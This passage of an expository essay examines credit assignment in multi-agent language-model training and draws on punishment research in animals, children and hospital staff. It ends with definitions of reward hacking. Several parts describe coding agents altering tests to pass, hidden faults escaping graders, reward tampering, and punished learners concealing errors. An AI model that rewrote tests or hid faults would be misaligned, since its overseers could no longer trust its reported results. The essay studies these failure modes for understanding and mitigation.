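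Reward hiding can let a mistaken order survive for a long time. A sub-manager earns no reward for acting on evidence that the order is wrong, and it may be unable to judge the order because it has no information about its manager's task. Only penalties the manager itself receives can correct the order. Dayan and Hinton concede that a sub-manager with that information could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager.

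The same would be true of a team of coding agents. If a planning agent orders a rewrite of the wrong file, the agent that rewrites it still earns its reward, though the fault remains. If the order is to make a test pass, the agent can satisfy it by altering the test. Dayan and Hinton's system also hides from a super-manager how its manager carried out a command. In a coding team with that rule, an agent two levels up would not see that the test had been altered.

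### Internal markets

John Holland's bucket brigade, which he described in 1985, has no managers. Simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it, and any reward from outside goes to whichever rule is acting when it arrives. Qi, Qu and colleagues, in *Economy of Minds*, apply nearly the same scheme to language-model agents. If agent a wins the auction with bid b and then receives reward r, the agents' wealth W changes as follows:

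- W_a becomes W_a − b + r
- W_previous becomes W_previous + b

The first winner in an episode has no previous winner to pay, so it pays its bid to the house. Suppose one agent bids 2 and locates a software fault, a second bids 5 and writes a patch, and a third bids 8 and submits the patch. A successful patch earns an external reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives from the next agent or from outside | Net if the patch passes | Net if it fails |
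|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locator | 2 | 5 | +3 | +3 |
| Patcher | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| Submitter | 8 | 10 or 0 | +2 | −8 |

When the patch fails, the submitter takes the whole loss, even if the patcher made the mistake. Prices then pass the blame back to earlier agents. Submitters that pay 8 for bad patches go bankrupt, and those that buy only good patches survive. The patcher of bad patches then has no buyer and loses the 5 it paid. After enough failures, the locators that misdirect it lose their buyers as well. No part of the system has to work out who was at fault, but the loss may take many episodes to reach the right agent.

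This only works under certain rules. Jürgen Schmidhuber added the rule that trades must conserve money, and Eric Baum also enforced ownership strictly, so that only the agent that has bought the right to act may act and collect the next payment. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) tested the resulting system, his Hayek Machine, on block-stacking puzzles, and it learned to solve harder ones than any earlier learning algorithm had. Baum's earlier paper, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, found that an agent's price comes to estimate the future reward from using it, so a new agent can enter the market only if its expected value is higher than that of its direct competitors.

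The bug-fixing market can be used to see what goes wrong without these rules. Suppose a bookkeeping error credits each seller with 5 while charging the buyer only 4. Two agents can now sell the right to act back and forth, and each gains 1 per round trip while the fault stays where it is. If trades conserve money, a round trip at a constant price leaves both agents exactly where they started. (Potential-based shaping stops a learner from collecting a bonus by going in circles for the same reason.)

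If money is conserved but ownership is loose, an idle agent can attach itself to the patcher's turn and take half of the submitter's payment. The idle agent gains 4 for doing nothing. The patcher paid 5 and gets back 4, so it loses money on every successful patch and goes bankrupt. Loose ownership would also let an agent damage code it hadn't paid for, whereas an owner that damages its code has to sell it for less.

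Even with both rules in force, an agent's income depends on what the next agent will buy. A patcher can sell a patch with a hidden fault for 8, and the submitter bears the loss when the fault is found. This favours submitters that check what they buy. But if the final tests don't detect the fault, no agent loses anything, so the market creates no incentive to correct it.

Qi and colleagues tested their market on mathematics problems, limiting each agent to about 128 tokens of output. A population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B began at 15.9% correct, peaked at 57.0% and averaged 43.9%. The same model working alone without that limit has a published score of 51.9%. The market's peak score was higher than this, but its average was lower. Qi and colleagues replaced the prompts of bankrupt agents but never trained the model's weights, so these results can't show how a market would work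 as a training signal for the models themselves.

### Correct steps in failed answers

A language model that works alone has no internal market, and usually no manager, to assign blame to particular steps, so GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a failed answer too. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) measured how this affects the correct answers.

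One study used three small models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight responses to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept the problems with both right and wrong responses. For each of these, they started again from the original weights, made a single GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct responses had changed. It should have gone up, but for some problems it barely rose, and for others it fell. In one model, it fell for a significant share of the problems. The study calls both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

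When they repeated the update without the penalties, the correct responses gained much more, often several times as much. The worst cases were problems where the wrong responses were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The model listed all the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. The penalty also fell on the correct list of primes, which the right answers needed too. In their analysis, the damage is greatest where the model's internal state in the wrong answer closely resembles its state in a right one.

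A model trained without any penalties averaged 1.3 points lower across five mathematics tests than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The researchers propose a selective penalty instead. For every token in a wrong response, the method calculates how much penalizing it would lower the probability of the correct responses in the same group. If the result is above a threshold, the method reduces or removes that token's penalty. In single-update tests, this made correct responses increase in probability more for every problem shown, while sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little.

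The effect on finished models was smaller. The selective penalty beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 0.8 to 2.4 points for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Some of the tests are very short, and most of the 0.8-point gain comes from one extra problem on a thirty-problem competition. The evidence for displacement is stronger than the evidence that the selective penalty helps.

The method also relies on the evaluator to identify correct responses. If the only attempts that passed had altered the test, the method would spare the steps in failed attempts that most resembled the passing attempts.

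*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a related team, reports a more severe form in models of 3 and 7 billion parameters that were trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and scored only on the final answer. In the run it describes in most detail, the probability of correct responses first stagnated, then fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120. The reward kept rising during that decline, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates became enormous and training collapsed. All four models tested collapsed within 300 steps.

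The first action in this task is usually a search query, and a good query can still lead to a wrong answer. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as a search that led to a correct answer. GRPO penalised those searches along with the rest of each wrong response. The probability of the first action fell faster than the second's, and eventually the model began to write nonsense instead of queries.

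The paper's remedy leaves the penalties in place. It adds a term to the training loss when an update makes an action less probable in a response that scored at or above average, and the term counts only the tokens whose probability fell. When this term had enough weight, none of the four models collapsed. Averaged over seven test sets, the 7-billion-parameter base model answered 48.0% of questions exactly, up from 35.0% at the best point plain GRPO reached before collapsing. For the smaller base model, a variant that gave the term less weight on the answer tokens raised the figure from 31.2% to 44.0%, a relative gain of 41%, although the paper gives 45.2%.

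A penalty of this kind also keeps the model closer to its earlier version, which could stabilize training whatever caused the collapse. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the remedy works than that displacement alone caused the collapse. PPO had stayed comparatively stable on the same kind of task, so scoring only the final answer does not inevitably lead to collapse.

### Credit among language-model agents

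When several language models work together, one score may cover all their messages. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a difference reward to a pair of agents. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver uses it to give the final answer. To find the Thinker's contribution, the method has the Solver answer the same problem alone and subtracts that score from the pair's. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets no credit. The Solver's contribution can't be measured in the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

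This method raised accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward for the four models trained with GRPO. Results on other tests were mixed. On a short competition set, one model scored 15 points higher than with the shared reward and another scored 12.5 points lower. The method also used more computation than the shared reward, because the Solver made separate attempts.

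Li and colleagues tried a second method in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The final answer still sets the main score at +1 or −1, and the ratings adjust it slightly. An agent with a higher rating gets more credit for a right answer and more blame for a wrong one. So on a problem that the pair gets right more than half the time, an agent can raise its average reward by rating itself more highly, whatever it contributed. The damage is limited because the adjustment is small.

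The best-supported result from 2026 comes from *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its method, C3, keeps the full record of a team's run and replaces one message at a time. To value a message, C3 returns to the point just before it, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to a final score. Each alternative's credit is its average score minus the average score of the others.

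This differs from removing the agent. A team that suddenly receives no message from one of its members may behave in ways it never otherwise would, and the comparison then measures the value of the agent's presence rather than of this particular message. In the example with three sites, C3 would keep C and B in place and compare A staying on site 1, for a score of 2, with A moving to site 3, for a score of 3. This comparison directly identifies A's better option, provided that A sometimes proposes it.

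Because C3 actually runs the alternatives, Chen and colleagues could check the credit directly, as well as by the team it produced. They used a pair of agents in which one writes a plan and the other writes the solution. C3's ranking of the alternatives, based on four runs each, had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on sixteen runs each. Two sixteen-run rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A network trained on the same runs to predict the value of each message reached 0.29.

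They then used the credit to train a two-agent team. Across five separate training runs, it scored 8.28 points higher on the 500 mathematics problems than a team trained with MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO. Training also used 37% fewer tokens than with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, because C3 regenerates only what comes after the replaced message. The five runs and the direct check on the credit make this stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' gains, but it covers only two agents and problems with known answers.

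*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of the field, lists the growth in computation with run length and number of messages as C3's main limitation. Chen and colleagues found that the noise in each estimate depends on how many runs a message gets and how much their scores vary, not on the number of agents. But if a fixed total of eight runs has to cover five messages, each message gets fewer than two on average, and a single alternative has nothing to be compared with.

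C3 also needs a record of everything that affects what happens next. For agents that only exchange text, the messages are enough. A coding agent also changes files. If the system doesn't record those changes and restore them before each rerun, an edit made in one run can affect the score of the next, and a message could get credit or blame for an unrecorded change.

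## What punished animals and people learn to avoid and to hide

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether punishment weakens a behaviour permanently or only suppresses it for a while. In 1938 Skinner trained rats to press a lever for food, then stopped the food and had the lever slap some of them on the paw when they pressed it. The slapped rats pressed less at first but later sped up, and by the time they stopped, they had pressed about as many times in total as rats that were never slapped. William Estes obtained similar results in 1944 and attributed the temporary drop to anxiety, which soon wore off. Skinner took such findings to mean that punishment doesn't work in the long run, and the inhabitants of the utopia in his novel *Walden Two* (1948) don't use it.

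In *Punishment*, Richard Solomon (1964) called the scientific basis for this view "shabby". He had spent years training dogs and rats with electric shocks, and his review of the animal experiments found that the effect of punishment ranged from a slight increase in the behaviour to its complete disappearance, depending on how the experimenter used it.

### When punishment suppresses a behaviour

Solomon reported that the effects of shock change in an orderly way as the current rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only rouse the animal, and it may even come to treat them as a signal for food. Somewhat stronger shocks stop the behaviour temporarily, and the animal then recovers completely. Still stronger ones cause a lasting reduction in the behaviour, and the strongest stop it with no observable recovery. Two careful laboratories could therefore publish opposite findings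 about punishment just by using different currents. Animals also get used to punishment, so a shock that starts weak and slowly grows tends to suppress behaviour less than one that is strong from the beginning.

A punishment generally works better the sooner it follows the behaviour, but its effect also depends on what else is happening. A cat shocked while eating becomes afraid and is slow to eat in that place again, and a few repetitions can lead it to starve itself. If the same shock instead comes before the food, as a signal that food is available, the cat may start eating within five seconds, and its appetite seems unharmed.

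Nathan Azrin and William Holz reached similar conclusions about strength and timing in their 1966 chapter on punishment. They also reported that punishing every response suppresses a behaviour more than punishing only some responses, but that the behaviour returns faster once the punishment stops. One likely reason is that a rat used to a shock for every press can tell from a single shock-free press that the rule has changed, while a rat used to a shock for every tenth press can't.

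Azrin and Holz also advised experimenters to make sure the animal has no unauthorised way to escape the punishment. Some rats avoided shocks from a metal grid floor by lying on their backs, where their fur insulated them, and kept pressing the lever.

Whether punishment corrects behavior depends most directly on whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who taught animals one route to food and then punished them for taking it. When the animals stopped using that route, the experimenters opened a new one that also led to food. The animals never went back to the old route. Solomon argues that even a very mild punishment can have a long-lasting effect when the animal has a rewarded alternative. Most experiments that had found only temporary suppression had offered no alternative, so the animal had to risk the shock or go hungry.

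The more recent paper *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours* reports a similar result in rats that were punished unpredictably for seeking or taking cocaine. The rats were better able to hold back when they could also get sugar by poking their noses into a hole, in some conditions even after a long history of taking the drug.

Offering an alternative can also make punishment too effective, so that animals keep following a rule when it no longer serves any purpose. Solomon's laboratory swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. When horsemeat was later the only food available, the puppies would starve rather than eat it.

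The effect of punishment also depends on how the animal earns its reward. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* compared rats rewarded after about twenty presses on average with rats rewarded for their first press after about a minute, and concluded that the schedule changes how sensitive rats are to punishment. A rat on the timed schedule can skip most of its presses without losing much reward. On the counted schedule, each skipped press delays the next reward, so a rat that presses less to avoid punishment loses more.

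Psychologists have also disagreed about how punishment works. One theory holds that it never weakens a behaviour directly. The animal does something else, the shock stops or fails to arrive, and the relief strengthens this other behaviour until it crowds out the punished one. Solomon suggested that, on this view, experimenters could make the effect of punishment last longer by keeping the shock on until the rat huddles in a corner. The rat would then have to lose both its fear and its habit of huddling before it pressed the lever again. But Dunham (1971) pointed out that a decade of research had produced no direct evidence that such alternative behaviours develop, or that they cause the punished behaviour to decline. It is an open question whether any particular behaviour replaces the punished one in an animal, whereas a penalised language model has to shift probability to other responses.

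### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

A rat can learn to avoid shocks by acting or by not acting. In one of Solomon's examples, a rat has five seconds to run down an alley before the floor shocks it, and it learns to run. In another, a hungry rat that has learned to run for food finds shocks in the alley and no food at the end, and it learns to stay where it is. The second rat can avoid the shock by doing anything that keeps it in the start box.

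In 1953 Solomon and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box divided in two by a barrier. Ten seconds after a signal came on, the dog got a severe shock that ended only when it jumped over the barrier. The dogs soon learned to jump before the shock. Solomon later wrote that many dogs in this kind of box began to jump reliably after 5 to 15 training trials. Dogs that had to lift a paw, which they do by reflex when shocked, took roughly 200 to 600 trials. Animals were also slowest to give up the responses they had learned fastest.

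The experimenters then switched off the shock. The dogs typically kept jumping for 200 trials or more, often faster than before. A dog that jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off, so it would have to stay put to find out that the shock was off.

However, missing information can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up experiment, Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne blocked the way with a glass barrier on some trials, so the dogs had to sit through the signal and find that no shock came. Most started jumping again once the barrier was gone. This much evidence that the shocks had stopped seems not to have ended their fear.

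Punishing the dogs for jumping didn't reliably stop them either. Solomon reports that when an experimenter punishes an avoidance response with the same unpleasant event that established it, the response usually becomes stronger at first. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished them for running. Rats punished with the event they had been trained to avoid took longer to stop running than rats punished with the other one. If a child lies to avoid a beating, a beating for lying might also strengthen the lying at first, though that is a long way to extrapolate from rats.

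### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never sat on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named a general bias the "hot stove effect" after this story. Learners repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and the results lower its estimate, but a learner that underrates an option stops choosing it and so gets no results that could raise the estimate.

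Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either +1.1 or −0.9 with equal chance. The risky option's average reward is ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 0.9 = +0.1, so it is the better choice. A learner tries the risky option once, then always chooses the option with the higher average so far. Half the time the first result is −0.9, so the learner switches permanently to the safe option and its estimate of the risky one stays at −0.9.

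A learner that gains on its first try may still give up later. If the results are +1.1, −0.9 and −0.9, the average falls to −0.23 and the learner leaves after the third try. That sequence has a probability of one in eight, which brings the share of learners that have given up by then to 62.5%. With unlimited tries, about 86% eventually abandon the better option, even though they all calculate their averages correctly. Requiring more tries before the learner judges the risky option reduces this share, but slowly. After a hundred tries, the learner would still see a negative average about 14% of the time.

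Learners avoid risky options most because a bad first result is more likely. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* uses this to explain why people might choose a salary over starting a business even if they don't dislike risk. One devastating loss is enough to make them stop trying, so they gain no further experience that might change their minds.

Unlike the cat, most learners don't drop an option entirely but choose it less often. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias still occurs in this case. In his example, an option's payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero but only one more if they don't. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an average below zero.

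Extra samples dilute a good start more than a bad one because more of them follow a good start. If the first two samples average +1, ten more with an expected value of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single extra sample brings the expected average up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the expected average across both is below zero.

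Even among learners who allow correctly for a small sample, the typical one can remain too pessimistic about whatever disappointed it early on. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start from a correct prior belief and weigh each new observation as probability theory requires. Their beliefs are unbiased on average. But if the prior and the payoffs both follow a normal distribution, and a more favourable belief leads to more sampling, most of these learners end up below the prior average, while a minority well above it balance them out.

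An obvious remedy is to show people what the rejected option would have given them. Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, tested this with 525 people recruited online. Each made 100 choices between a button that always gave 250 points and one that gave either 500 or nothing. For some participants, the chance of getting 500 rose steadily from 1% to 100% over the session. For others, it fell from 100% or stayed at 50%. Some participants saw only the result of the button they pressed, and others saw both results.

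When the chance stayed at 50%, people who saw both results chose the risky button 44% of the time, against 38% for those who saw only their own, a difference in the direction the hot stove effect predicts. But when the risky button improved over time, people stuck with the safe one well after the risky one had become better, even if they could see the results of both. Overall they chose the risky button 35% of the time when it was improving and 55% when it was getting worse, although the two versions paid the same on average over the session. As with the dogs behind glass, missing information explains part of the avoidance, and something like habit or a long memory explains the rest. The average bonus was only 26 cents, so people may not have been trying very hard.

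*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists other influences on the hot stove effect, including whether the learner can take precautions and what it believes caused the bad result. A cat that could turn off the stove, or knew why the lid was hot, would have less reason to stay away. The review also mentions that people who lived through economic disasters such as the Great Depression later took fewer financial risks. This fits the effect, but those people may also have had good reasons for caution that younger investors lacked.

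Denrell and March found that learners are less biased against risky and new options when they respond less to their results, whether because they learn slowly, learn imprecisely or have unreliable memories. Such learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. A penalty strong enough to stop a harmful behaviour after one occurrence will stop a useful one just as fast if its first result happens to be poor.

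### The lion argument

Looking at something is also an action, and it can have unpleasant results. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers what would follow if the brain learned to look the same way it learns to act. His essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* starts from a published dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both write about AI risk.

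1. The parts of the brain that make plans learn from how good the results feel. A person who visits lion country and gets mauled becomes less likely to plan another visit.
2. Recognising a lion feels bad, because it means panic and a ruined day.
3. If the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes take in, learned from the same feelings, it would learn not to recognise lions.
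4. People do go on recognising lions.
5. The visual cortex must therefore learn in some other way.

Alexander concludes that training with pleasant and unpleasant results improves brain regions that are basically behavioural, but would worsen those that are basically epistemic, which work out what is true.

Many tasks don't fit neatly into either group. Suppose someone notices a large yellowish blob at the edge of her vision. To find out whether it is a lion, she has to turn her head, which is a movement like any other and has a fair chance of revealing something unpleasant. Alexander thinks most people would turn their heads, but he compares her situation to that of someone who suspects he is behind on his taxes, dreads opening his budgeting program, and lets his finances get worse.

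He suggests, as speculation, that because taxes are new in evolutionary terms, the brain may handle them partly with circuits that reward and punishment can train and partly with circuits that they can't. If all the circuits were trainable, people could teach themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and even a letter from the tax office couldn't convince them otherwise. If only a few were, people could still learn not to check whether their taxes were done. He offers the same account of motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is comfortable. Someone who wants to know whether a favourite policy worked has to decide which sources to read, how much attention to give each, and how far to change their mind. Learning to avoid unpleasant results could slightly corrupt each decision.

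Steps 1 to 5 follow if the third premise is accepted, but several readers did not accept it. Alexander published their objections with his replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One objection is that reinforcement learning compares the actions available in a situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, and an animal has to recognise the lion to know which situation it is in, so recognition would be rewarded through the better action it makes possible. Several other readers added that the pain of seeing a lion is small compared with the pain of being eaten by one.

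Whether a learner comes to recognise a threat depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that it loses 10 points immediately for recognising a lion, and 1,000 points a moment later for failing to. A learner that counts both penalties will learn to see lions, but one that counts only the immediate penalty will learn not to. Discounting, which gives later penalties less weight, covers the cases in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1,000 points counts for less than an immediate loss of 10 once it is 44 time steps away. A lion attacks within a few steps, but a tax office can take years to act on an unpaid bill. The same ordinary learning rule could therefore lead people to notice lions and leave tax bills unopened, even if the two cases don't involve different kinds of brain region.

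Alexander answers with a thought experiment in which he buys Bitcoin, intends not to sell before he retires, and checks the price every day. A green arrow makes him feel clever and a red one makes him feel stupid. Since he isn't selling, no later loss punishes him for misreading the arrow, so on a simple reinforcement account he should gradually come to see red arrows as green, but he doesn't. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that delayed punishment alone keeps perception accurate. But he admits that the visual cortex might learn from rewards at a more general level, where any change that made him see red arrows as green would also damage the rest of his eyesight.

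Another reader, drawing on research into dopamine, suggested that the brain region that directs visual attention gets its own reward when something scary or exciting happens. Noticing a lion would then reward that region even though the lion is bad for the animal. The decision to open an email would depend on other regions, which learn from how well life is going in general. This is consistent with Alexander's conclusion that looking and planning learn from different signals, but not with his idea that perception isn't trained by reward at all. The reader included caveats, and the published comments include no experiment that tests the proposal.

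Evolution could also have protected eyesight without any individual animal learning that it needs to see predators. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow but accurate signal, such as death or bankruptcy, limits the errors of a faster, learned one. Animals that learned not to see lions would have left few descendants. People who leave tax letters unopened have not faced comparable selection.

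### Other explanations of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning has explanations that don't involve faulty learning. People who argue for a policy may want it for themselves and not care whether it is good for everyone. Alexander accepts that this happens but thinks it leaves out the many people who sincerely believe whatever suits them. The biologist Robert Trivers thought sincere bias evolved because people who believe their own case argue for it more convincingly. Alexander replies that this explains why such a bias would evolve but not how the brain produces it. He thinks it would be hard for genes to specify a new way of handling information, and easier for evolution to extend a learning process the brain already has. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but his argument is based on plausibility and not on evidence from brains.

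Another explanation is that ignorance is sometimes useful in dealing with other people. A neighbour who wants to deliver a lecture may give up if nobody meets his eye, whereas a lion attacks whether or not its victim has seen it. People may avoid a letter from the tax office because avoidance works on neighbours. Another reader proposed that the attention a thought gets depends on how likely it is to be right, multiplied by how much it would be worth if right. On abstract questions, people rarely get clear feedback about how likely a thought is to be right, so its worth if right would mostly determine how much attention it gets.

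These explanations lead to different remedies. If people avoid tax letters because the consequences are too far away, quicker consequences should help. If opening the letter hurts them more than it is worth, it would be better to make the letter less painful. If ignorance protects them socially, neither change would do much unless it also changed how other people used the information.

### Ugh fields and minds made of parts

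In 2010, Roko Mijic called the tax problem an "ugh field". Bensinger (2020), in *Aversion*, attributes it to conditioning: after repeated bad experiences, people flinch from even thinking about a serious problem, without noticing that they do. Mijic described the result as a "self-shadowing blind spot", because the flinch also hides that there is something to look at. A person who changes the subject whenever debts come to mind may not know he has made a choice, unlike someone who thinks about his debts, decides to ignore them, and can later reconsider.

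Laboratory evidence supports one part of this. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* explains that a signal an animal has learned to fear can itself serve as a punishment. If pressing a lever brings on a tone that used to come before a shock, the animal presses less. By analogy, an envelope from the tax office could punish opening the post even if the letter inside contained no bad news. The claim that a thought can be punished in the same way goes beyond this evidence. Mijic was describing a familiar experience, and he didn't test it.

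The same reasoning suggests that punishing errors could discourage people from looking for them. If it hurts to think "my plan has a flaw," then listing a plan's possible flaws will hurt too, and people will do it less. This too is speculation, and it can't always be true, since many people have learned to check their work because mistakes are painful.

Some writers go further and describe the mind as a group of parts that have their own goals, threaten one another and hide information from one another. On this account, someone who finds that schedules help her work may dread making them a few weeks later because the part of her that fears work has learned to block the method. Such descriptions can help people think about inner conflict, and therapists use versions of them, but they rest mostly on introspection, and simpler accounts fit the same cases. If schedules keep leading to unpleasant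 work, ordinary conditioning will make schedules unpleasant, even if no information is hidden between parts of the mind. To show that one part hides information from another, a researcher would first have to show that the mind contains that information.

### Investors who don't look

If unpleasant results teach people not to look, investors should check their accounts less often after bad news. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi found in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009) that Scandinavian and American investors checked the value of their portfolios more often in rising markets than in flat or falling ones. In *Financial Attention* (2016), Nachum Sicherman and colleagues tracked daily logins by a very large group of Americans with retirement accounts and found that logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined.

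By contrast, Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues (2014), in *The Meerkat Effect*, found that a smaller group of British investors checked their portfolios more often after both rises and falls. Differences between the groups may explain the conflict, since someone saving for a retirement decades away has less reason to react to a bad day than someone who trades regularly.

Even where the effect appears, a 9.5% drop in logins is modest, and logging in less isn't clearly a mistake. Investors who hear on the news that the market has fallen already know roughly what their accounts will show, and long-term savers who don't look can't panic and sell. Logging in corresponds to Alexander's example of turning the head, because it is an action that brings in information, but the login data are no evidence that investors misread the numbers once they have logged in.

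An experiment with rats shows that punishment can also make a learner check for information more often. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats had to choose the correct lever and could press another one to see which it was. When wrong choices began to bring shocks, the rats checked more often, both when checking told them something new and when it didn't. After the shocks stopped, most returned to their earlier rate. But sign-trackers, rats that are especially drawn to cues associated with reward, kept checking more often than before the shocks, much as Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping.

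These rats could use what they saw to prevent the shock. An investor can't undo a loss by looking at it, and a man who opens an old tax bill may feel the pain at once but benefit from paying only much later. A penalty for being wrong can therefore encourage checking when the error can still be fixed, but discourage it when checking would only confirm the error.

### Children and nurses who don't tell

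People can know about their own errors and still hide them from whoever punishes them. Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee's *A Punitive Environment Fosters Children's Dishonesty* (2011) studied 84 children aged three and four at two private schools in West Africa. One school used corporal punishment, including beating and pinching, even for minor offences, while the other used milder methods such as scolding and time-outs.

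Each child sat facing away from a toy and tried to guess what it was from the sound it made. The experimenter then told the child not to peek and left the room. Most of the children peeked. When asked later, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school denied it, compared with a little over half of those from the other school. The experimenter also asked what they thought the toy was. Naming it straight away would expose the lie, and the children from the punitive school were better at avoiding this mistake.

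The harsh punishments hadn't taught the children to resist temptation, at least not in this game, but they may have taught them to hide that they had given in. The study's weakness is that it compares only two schools. Parents had chosen the schools, and families that choose a strict school may also be strict at home or differ in other ways that affect lying. Testing more pupils from the same two schools wouldn't solve this problem.

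Adults at work may do the same. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) surveyed the staff of eight units in two hospitals while other researchers recorded errors in giving patients drugs. She expected the better-led teams with better working relationships to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher.

Edmondson suspected that the good teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found large differences in how openly people discussed errors, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In some units nurses expected blame and kept quiet, while in others they reported mistakes so that the team could prevent the next one.

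Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 16, while another makes 40 and reports 4. A manager who penalises each reported error would punish the safer unit four times as heavily. That unit could then escape most of its penalties by reporting only 4 errors, without preventing any.

Edmondson's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. She studied only eight units, formed her explanation after seeing the unexpected result, and could not count undetected errors. Some of the open units may therefore have actually made more mistakes. The blind ranking makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because an observer who had not seen the error figures still tended to rank units with more recorded errors as more open.

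Concealment also produces its own hot stove effect. A nurse who reports an error and gets a harsh reprimand may never report another, even after a kinder manager takes over. She would have to risk reporting an error to learn that the new manager responds differently, and each error she hides successfully goes unpunished, just as the dogs avoided a shock each time they jumped. The new manager sees a unit with few errors and has no obvious reason to tell anyone that reporting them would be safe.

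## Proxy signals and reward hacking

A hospital unit manager wants to know how many errors the nurses make, but can only count the ones they report. This count is a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Most machine learning depends on proxies. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) lists common examples, such as user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

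Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy by means the designer did not intend. An unforeseen method is not necessarily a hack. If a coding agent fixes a bug in a way no programmer had thought of, its trainer would be glad to accept the fix. When an agent hacks its reward, the trainer would want to withdraw the score after learning how the agent got it.

### Mistakes, tampering and reward-seeking

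Reward hacking raises the learner's proxy reward, whereas an honest mistake usually lowers it. Reward tampering is a special case of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes it as corrupting the process that generates the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the score.

Reward-seeking, by contrast, concerns why a model behaves as it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (any evaluator that scores or monitors the model) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

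| What the coding agent does | Score | The fault | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the bug report and writes a patch that fails | Low | Remains | Honest mistake |
| Stores the answers to the visible tests | High | Remains | Reward hacking |
| Rewrites the test so that it passes | High | Remains | Reward hacking by tampering |
| Repairs the fault because it believes the grader will check | High | Gone | Reward-seeking without hacking |

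Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same researchers' study, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". This is reward hacking, but the model may do it out of narrow habit, without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly if its grader is accurate.

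Tampering is not sharply distinct from other reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering, provided that its effects are visible in the state of the environment. If a trainer compares the test files before and after each attempt and scores any change as a failure, rewriting a test is treated like any other failed attempt. Other cases fall in between. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. It didn't alter the camera or the evaluator, but it controlled what the evaluator saw.

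Honest mistakes can also turn into reward hacking. Suppose an agent writes a patch that overlooks a rare case no test covers. The patch passes, and training reinforces whatever produced it. This first omission is a mistake. But if the agent eventually stops handling rare cases because attempts that skip them score just as well and finish sooner, it is reward hacking, even though no single patch looks different from the first.

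### The boat and the hospital

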